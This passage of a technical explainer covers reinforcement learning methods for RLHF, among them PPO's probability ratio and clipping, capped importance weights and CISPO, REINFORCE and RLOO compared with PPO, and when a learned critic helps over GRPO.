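The two-reply policy from earlier shows how the correction works. Reply A earns 1, reply B earns 0, and the batch was sampled when $p$, the probability of A, was 0.5. An update has since raised $p$ to 0.6, where the true gradient is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Half the replies in the batch are A, so the uncorrected estimate averages $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. Multiplying this by the ratio for A, $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, gives 0.24.

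PPO maximises $\rho_t \hat A_t$, before clipping. Since $\nabla \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, the gradient is

$$\rho_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

At the first update on a batch, the two policies are identical, so $\rho_t = 1$ and the gradient is exactly the vanilla policy gradient with a critic. With only one update per batch, this is always the case. According to Lambert, one to four updates per batch are common. The open Tülu 3 models used four at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but one at 405 billion to keep training stable. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses 16.

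The correction is only approximate for a whole completion. The 500th token depends on the 499 before it, whose probabilities have also changed, so an exact correction would multiply all 500 ratios together. If each ratio were 1.01, the product would be about 145, and a few completions could dominate the batch. PPO avoids this by using only each token's own ratio. GSPO, another relative of GRPO, uses one ratio per completion, the geometric mean of the token ratios.

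### Clipping

The ratio corrects for a policy that has moved, but nothing in it stops the policy from moving too far on one noisy batch. PPO therefore maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token gives no gradient in two cases:

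- its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2
- its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8

In both cases, the policy has already moved the token's probability more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. For a token with positive advantage, PPO stops increasing the probability beyond 0.60 if it started at 0.50, or beyond 0.012 if it started at 0.01.

The minimum keeps the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose a token has a positive advantage but its ratio has fallen to 0.5. The clipped term is flat at $0.8\hat A_t$, but the minimum is the unclipped term, $0.5\hat A_t$, which still has a nonzero gradient, so the update can raise the token's probability again.

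Clipping is weaker than a hard limit on how far a token's probability can move. It removes the token's own contribution to the gradient, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can still raise its probability well past 1.2 times the old value.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while penalising the KL divergence from the old policy instead averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mostly because the policy for one task, a running robot, ended up far worse than random. These policies were small networks trained from scratch, which is very different from training a pretrained language model with a KL penalty toward its starting version. Ahmadian and colleagues questioned whether such a model needs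 the same protection.

### Four models in memory

PPO for RLHF usually keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the frozen starting model for the KL penalty, and the critic. In *REINFORCE*, Wolfe lists this memory use as one of the main drawbacks of online methods such as PPO. REINFORCE and RLOO need only the first three models.

If all four models are the same size, dropping the critic saves more than a quarter of the memory. The reward model and the starting model only have to run, whereas the policy and the critic are trained, which also requires storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Attaching a small output layer, a *value head*, to the policy network takes less memory than a separate critic, because the policy and the critic then share almost all their weights.

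### How ARENA teaches it

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that trains people for technical work in AI safety. Its reinforcement learning week follows much the same order as the argument above. The January and February 2026 run included policy gradients, PPO and RLHF, and the run that began in May added rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct answers to maths problems. In ARENA's own survey, participants' average confidence that they could build a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of 10 during that run.

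An unofficial companion to the course, arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, starts with the policy gradient and the advantage, then adds GAE and clipping. Students train PPO on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy takes four numbers as input, outputs one of two pushes, and earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. The simulation is fast and every quantity is visible, so students can find mistakes before they move on to a language model.

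In the RLHF exercises, the same update trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The input is now the prompt and the text so far rather than four numbers, and each action is a token from a vocabulary rather than one of two pushes. The reward arrives once, at the end. The critic is a value head. The first reward is the number of full stops, and an optional exercise compares runs with and without the KL penalty.

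ARENA students seem to meet REINFORCE as a derivation and to write their first policy gradient code as part of PPO. Quarel's (2023) lecture slides for the course, *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun*, derive the vanilla policy gradient with the same logarithm identity that gives REINFORCE. But the course's surveys cover building PPO agents and DQN agents, which learn the value of each action, and the companion has no separate REINFORCE exercise. This evidence is indirect, and the official exercises may include a REINFORCE exercise.

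### Why the ratio still matters with one update per batch

With one update per batch, the ratio should always be 1, so one could delete it. In current systems it often isn't 1, for reasons that have little to do with reusing data.

Lambert writes that large training runs now put generation and training on separate groups of chips. Reasoning models can write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and if training waits for the slowest answer, most of the hardware sits idle. Many systems therefore keep generating while the weights change, so the answers come from a slightly outdated policy.

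The software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even when their weights are identical, because they use different numerical precision and divide up the arithmetic differently. The ratio between these probabilities can therefore differ from 1 before any update.

*Truncated importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio, up to a cap $C$:

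$$\min(\rho_t,\,C)\;\hat A_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. Open Instruct, one of several open training libraries that use the method, sets the cap at $C = 2$. The cap adds a little bias but prevents a few huge ratios from dominating the update. PPO can use this weight too. Careful implementations recompute the old probabilities on the training system, so that PPO's own ratio measures only changes in the policy and the capped weight corrects for the mismatch between systems. Without the recomputation, PPO clips a ratio that already differs from 1 before the first step.

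CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization) uses much the same update in place of PPO's clipped objective. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) after finding that clipping removed certain rare tokens after the first update on each batch. Rare tokens reach the limit easily, as the example of 0.01 and 0.012 shows, and some of them mark important steps in the model's reasoning. CISPO clips the ratio, treats it as a fixed number, and multiplies it by the ordinary policy gradient, which gives REINFORCE with a bounded weight on each token. MiniMax still used it in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

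The table compares the factor that multiplies $\hat A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ under PPO ($\varepsilon = 0.2$) and under a weight capped at 2, a typical setting for both CISPO and truncated importance sampling.

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | Capped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Positive | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
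| Negative | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) notes that PPO's clipped tokens have no reward gradient, whereas tokens with a capped weight still have one. PPO also sets no upper limit on the weight of a token with a negative advantage that has become more likely, so some libraries add a second limit at a ratio of 3.

The zeros bias PPO's update. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) considers a token whose ratio is above the limit and whose true advantage is zero, but whose estimated advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the estimates are +1 and −1 and the ratio is 1.5, the unclipped factors are +1.5 and −1.5, which cancel. PPO sets the positive one to zero, so the average is −0.75, and noise alone pushes the token's probability down. Removing the clip removes this bias, but large weights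 can then amplify the noise, which is the reason for the cap.

*Tapered off-policy REINFORCE*, which Le Roux and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies one weight to each whole completion. A completion with a positive reward gets a weight of 1, however unlikely it has become under the current policy. A completion with a negative reward is weighted by its probability ratio, capped at 1. For example, if the current policy is a tenth as likely to write the completion as the policy that generated it, the weight is 0.1. The update therefore lowers a bad completion's probability less strongly as that completion becomes less likely.

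With a capped ratio, a constant added to every reward can still bias the update. A baseline adds no bias when the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, but that holds only for samples from the current policy. In the two-reply example with $p = 0.6$ and a batch from $p = 0.5$, this gradient averages $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.1$. A constant of 10 left in the rewards would then shift the average update by −1, against a true gradient of 0.24. The full ratio cancels this shift, but a capped one may not. Marek and Ryabinin's *score centering* (2026) computes the average gradient of the log-probability at each token position and subtracts it. Lambert reports that many leading labs quietly use this method. An exact calculation would require storing the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so in practice systems save only the probabilities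 of the most likely tokens and approximate the rest.

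## Does RLHF work as well with REINFORCE as with PPO?

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that RLHF needs few of PPO's additions, because they solve problems that a pretrained language model mostly doesn't have. The model starts with most of its probability on a few tokens, so it can tolerate noisy gradients. Its policy changes slowly from batch to batch, so it rarely needs clipping. The reward comes only at the end of the completion, so the whole completion can be treated as one action.

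The team tested this on two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, and two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarise, and Anthropic-HH contains conversations that test whether a model is helpful and harmless. They trained Pythia on both datasets and Llama only on Anthropic-HH. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer.

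### Can a pretrained model tolerate the noise?

Researchers had often judged REINFORCE too noisy for training models to generate text, where each step offers tens of thousands of possible tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that the models in that earlier work started from random or weak weights. A model that chooses uniformly from 32,000 tokens, only one of which is good, needs 32,000 tries on average to find it, but only 16 if earlier training has narrowed the choice to 16 tokens.

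Their Llama model was close to the second case after supervised tuning. After the first token of an answer, it put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token at each step and more than 90% on the top 16. This shows that the model had few plausible choices, but it is only indirect evidence about how noisy the gradient is.

A more direct test varied $\lambda$, a PPO setting that reduces noise when lowered but adds bias from the critic. The team trained Llama on Anthropic-HH with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell with each reduction, so the added bias did more harm than the lower noise did good. A more accurate critic would have added less bias, so how far this result generalises depends on the critic.

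### Does clipping do anything?

In the same setting, PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning clipping off did not hurt performance. Removing the probability ratio as well, with $\lambda = 1$, reduces PPO to the vanilla policy gradient, which performed slightly better, if anything.

This result depends partly on how the team trained. They used a low learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and took only two gradient steps per batch. At the first step the ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. With 16 gradient steps per batch, as in DAPO, the later updates may be further off-policy.

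In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained code models on fully off-policy data, a fixed collection of human-written programs, using REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and no ratio or clipping. One small Qwen model peaked after four passes through the data, but by the seventh pass it solved none of the problems in a basic Python benchmark. This shows that plain REINFORCE can fail badly on off-policy data. The experiment had no clipped version for comparison, so it doesn't establish that clipping would have prevented the collapse.

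### The win rates

The comparison included two methods outside the policy-gradient family. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. RAFT samples $k$ completions per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it.

| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
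|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, $k=2$ | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE, which treats the whole completion as one action, had win rates 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher than the token-by-token vanilla policy gradient. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points if the judgments are independent, so these gaps are too small to show that REINFORCE is better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the choice of action, because REINFORCE used a moving average as its baseline and the vanilla policy gradient used a critic. Even a tie supports using REINFORCE in practice, though, because it doesn't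 need a critic.

REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.1 points on TL;DR, about one and a half standard errors. On Anthropic-HH it beat PPO by 8.7 points with Pythia and 23.3 with Llama, gaps far too large to be sampling error in the test prompts.

RLOO did much better than PPO or REINFORCE, but it also trained on more completions. With $k=4$, it generates four per prompt, while the other two generate one. Its 7.2-point lead over REINFORCE on TL;DR therefore reflects both a better baseline and more samples.

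The results against DPO are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. DPO beat single-sample REINFORCE on both Anthropic-HH runs, by 1.1 points with Pythia and 6.6 with Llama. RLOO beat DPO in every comparison, but with Llama the margin was only 2.2 points with four samples and 0.3 with two.

RAFT is a fairer comparison for RLOO, since both can use the same number of samples. RLOO won all six matched comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. RAFT trains only on the best completion, whereas RLOO also learns from the worse ones.

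This difference also makes RAFT more sensitive than RLOO to noise in the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. At the two higher levels, RAFT's true reward dropped much more than RLOO's. Noise that is independent of the completion averages out of RLOO's gradient, although it makes each update less reliable. In RAFT, it changes which completion scores highest and is used for training. With enough noise, RAFT would train on a random sample of its own output, and its average update would be zero.

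Real reward models also make systematic errors, such as always preferring a certain style, and these don't average out under either method.

### Was PPO tuned well enough?

PPO's result with Llama looks suspicious because its answers were so short. They averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE, 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied only that "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model also explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, which put one-sentence answers at a disadvantage.

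RLOO earned a higher reward from the same reward model with answers more than three times as long, so a high reward didn't depend on such short answers. PPO evidently optimised the reward poorly in this run. With Llama, the vanilla policy gradient scored 20.3 points higher than PPO, although it also trains a critic. It uses the critic only as a baseline, so the critic's errors add noise to the gradient but no bias. Since clipping made little difference, a poor critic combined with $\lambda$ below 1 plausibly explains much of the gap.

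According to the appendix, the team tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO and the vanilla policy gradient, and also $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for RLOO and RAFT. The extra option didn't favour RLOO, because the team eventually used $10^{-6}$ for every method. But the search was limited, because $10^{-6}$ was the lowest value they tried and PPO has settings other than the learning rate.

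In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) also trained Pythia-6.9B with PPO on TL;DR, but got much better results. GPT-3.5 preferred their best model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, compared with the 67.6% that Ahmadian and colleagues reported for PPO. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judges differ and the higher figure comes from the best of several runs. Even so, it is hard to conclude from TL;DR that PPO is inherently worse than RLOO. *REBEL* (2024), which introduced another training method, lists PPO at 77.6% and RLOO with four samples at 77.9%, though the two figures come from different sources.

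Several choices could explain the better PPO result:

- The learning rate started at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, between the two values that Ahmadian and colleagues tried.
- Training used a million completions, whereas 600 steps of 512 prompts give PPO about 307,000.
- The critic started as a copy of the reward model, so it already had some ability to judge text.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues considered the last of these important for the first updates. They kept $\lambda$ at 0.95 and clipping at 0.2 and still got strong results on this task.

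Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reported that RLOO was competitive with PPO when GPT-4 judged the answers. Its main advantage was efficiency, as it used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran twice as fast with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter ones. This supports replacing PPO with RLOO to save memory and time, but not to improve the quality of answers.

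The original comparison used simulated win rates instead of human judges, and Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check these win rates against human preferences. They also didn't study over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. This gap matters most for the tests of $\lambda$ and clipping, where they measured only the reward.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that penalised reward can be misleading. Two of their 1-billion-parameter PPO runs achieved higher penalised rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred these two runs' summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to leave out spaces between words.

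### Where a critic helps

The answers in these experiments were short. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO's critic with GRPO's group mean on tasks of very different lengths, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods replaced PPO's clipping with the same rule for off-policy samples, so the comparison is about the advantage estimates.

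| Task | Batches where PPO led | PPO's lead | Batches where GRPO tied or led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, up to 4,096 tokens | 4 and 16 | 1.9–2.7 points | 1,024 and 4,096 |
| Computer terminal tasks, up to 64 turns | 128 and 512 | up to 5.9 points | 2,048 |

Batch size here means the number of completions or agent attempts per update, and the maths leads are for the best PPO variant. PPO did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as they grew. The reason is that averaging more samples reduces noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely the estimated gradient points in the true direction by

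$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the best alignment that even an unlimited batch could reach. A value of 1 means exactly the right direction. Bias from a critic lowers $c$, but a good critic also lowers $\nu$.

Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.7$ and $\nu = 200$, and a group mean gives $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. With 128 samples, the critic's alignment is 0.44 and the group mean's is 0.23. With 4,096 samples, the critic's is 0.68 and the group mean's is 0.78. The two are equal at a batch size of about 1,900.

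A critic is more useful on longer tasks because the noise can grow with every action. For REINFORCE with rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most the average squared length of the sum of the tokens' log-probability gradients. Each token's gradient averages to zero given the text before it, so the cross terms in that square average to zero and the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In a simulation of a running robot, GRPO's measured $\nu$ rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. At 200 actions, two of the three PPO variants still outperformed GRPO with 65,536 attempts per update.

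These results are more consistent with the 2024 experiments than they first appear. Ahmadian and colleagues trained on short answers with batches of 256 or 2,048 per gradient step. On the maths problems, GRPO caught up at batch sizes of 256 and 1,024 with the PPO variants that relied less on the critic's predictions. From 1,024 upward, it outperformed the variant that relied on them most, which agrees with the finding that low values of $\lambda$ hurt performance. In the simulated control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$) scored almost exactly the same as the PPO variant that relied on its predictions least. So a critic can be useful without the bias that comes from using its predictions in place of rewards.

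A critic also adds computing, and it does not always save more than it adds. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computing. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics were given information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the tests used to grade the task. In open-ended conversation, there would often be no equivalent information to give a critic.

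A critic may still help in conversations with many turns. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to pursue a goal in conversation while keeping a good relationship with the other speaker. With the same reward design, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model achieved its goal 9.9 percentage points more often when trained with PPO than with a multi-turn version of GRPO.

Their explanation is that conversations at the same turn can be in very different states. Suppose the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that by the fifth turn half of the conversations have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. A perfect critic would use 0.9 or 0.1 as the baseline, and its average squared error in predicting the reward would be 0.09. A group baseline of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, nearly three times as much. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the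 state and the reward, the variance grows by the same factor.

Wang and colleagues also gave a reward after every turn, so their task violates the assumption that reward comes only at the end. They kept part of the whole-completion idea by treating each utterance as one action and giving all its tokens the same advantage. The comparison involved only one model and one conversation partner, GPT-5.5, so it supports using a critic in this kind of task but doesn't establish a general ranking.

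Other researchers are trying to make critics more reliable. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that methods with a critic learned more from each sample than methods without one, and that critics that generate text did better in the long run than the usual critics, which output only a number. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues that critics are unstable because of how people train them. If so, some of the objections to PPO apply only when the critic is poorly trained.

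### What developers use

Many developers have dropped the critic, but fewer have dropped the rest of PPO. *Unlocking the Critic* describes the standard recipe for training reasoning models as replacing the critic with several samples per prompt. GRPO follows this recipe but keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. MiniMax's CISPO drops PPO's clipped objective as well as the critic.

RLOO is also in use. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it one of the most popular ways to estimate advantages for language models. *RLOO Trainer*, in Hugging Face's open training library TRL, implements the method and credits Ahmadian and colleagues. This is evidence that researchers can and do use RLOO, but it doesn't show which optimisers the largest labs use for their main models.

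Even without a critic, other design choices can matter as much as the choice between PPO and REINFORCE. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model to solve arithmetic puzzles with a calculator. After supervised tuning, it solved 35.8% of them on the first try. Of three methods without a critic, RLOO raised this to 56.6% and DAPO to 66.0%, while GRPO reached only 44.8% because its training collapsed after about 30 steps. DAPO discarded the 60.7% of prompt groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, so more of each batch carried a learning signal. It also used a much looser clipping range than GRPO, 0.2 to 0.28 instead of 0.001, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.
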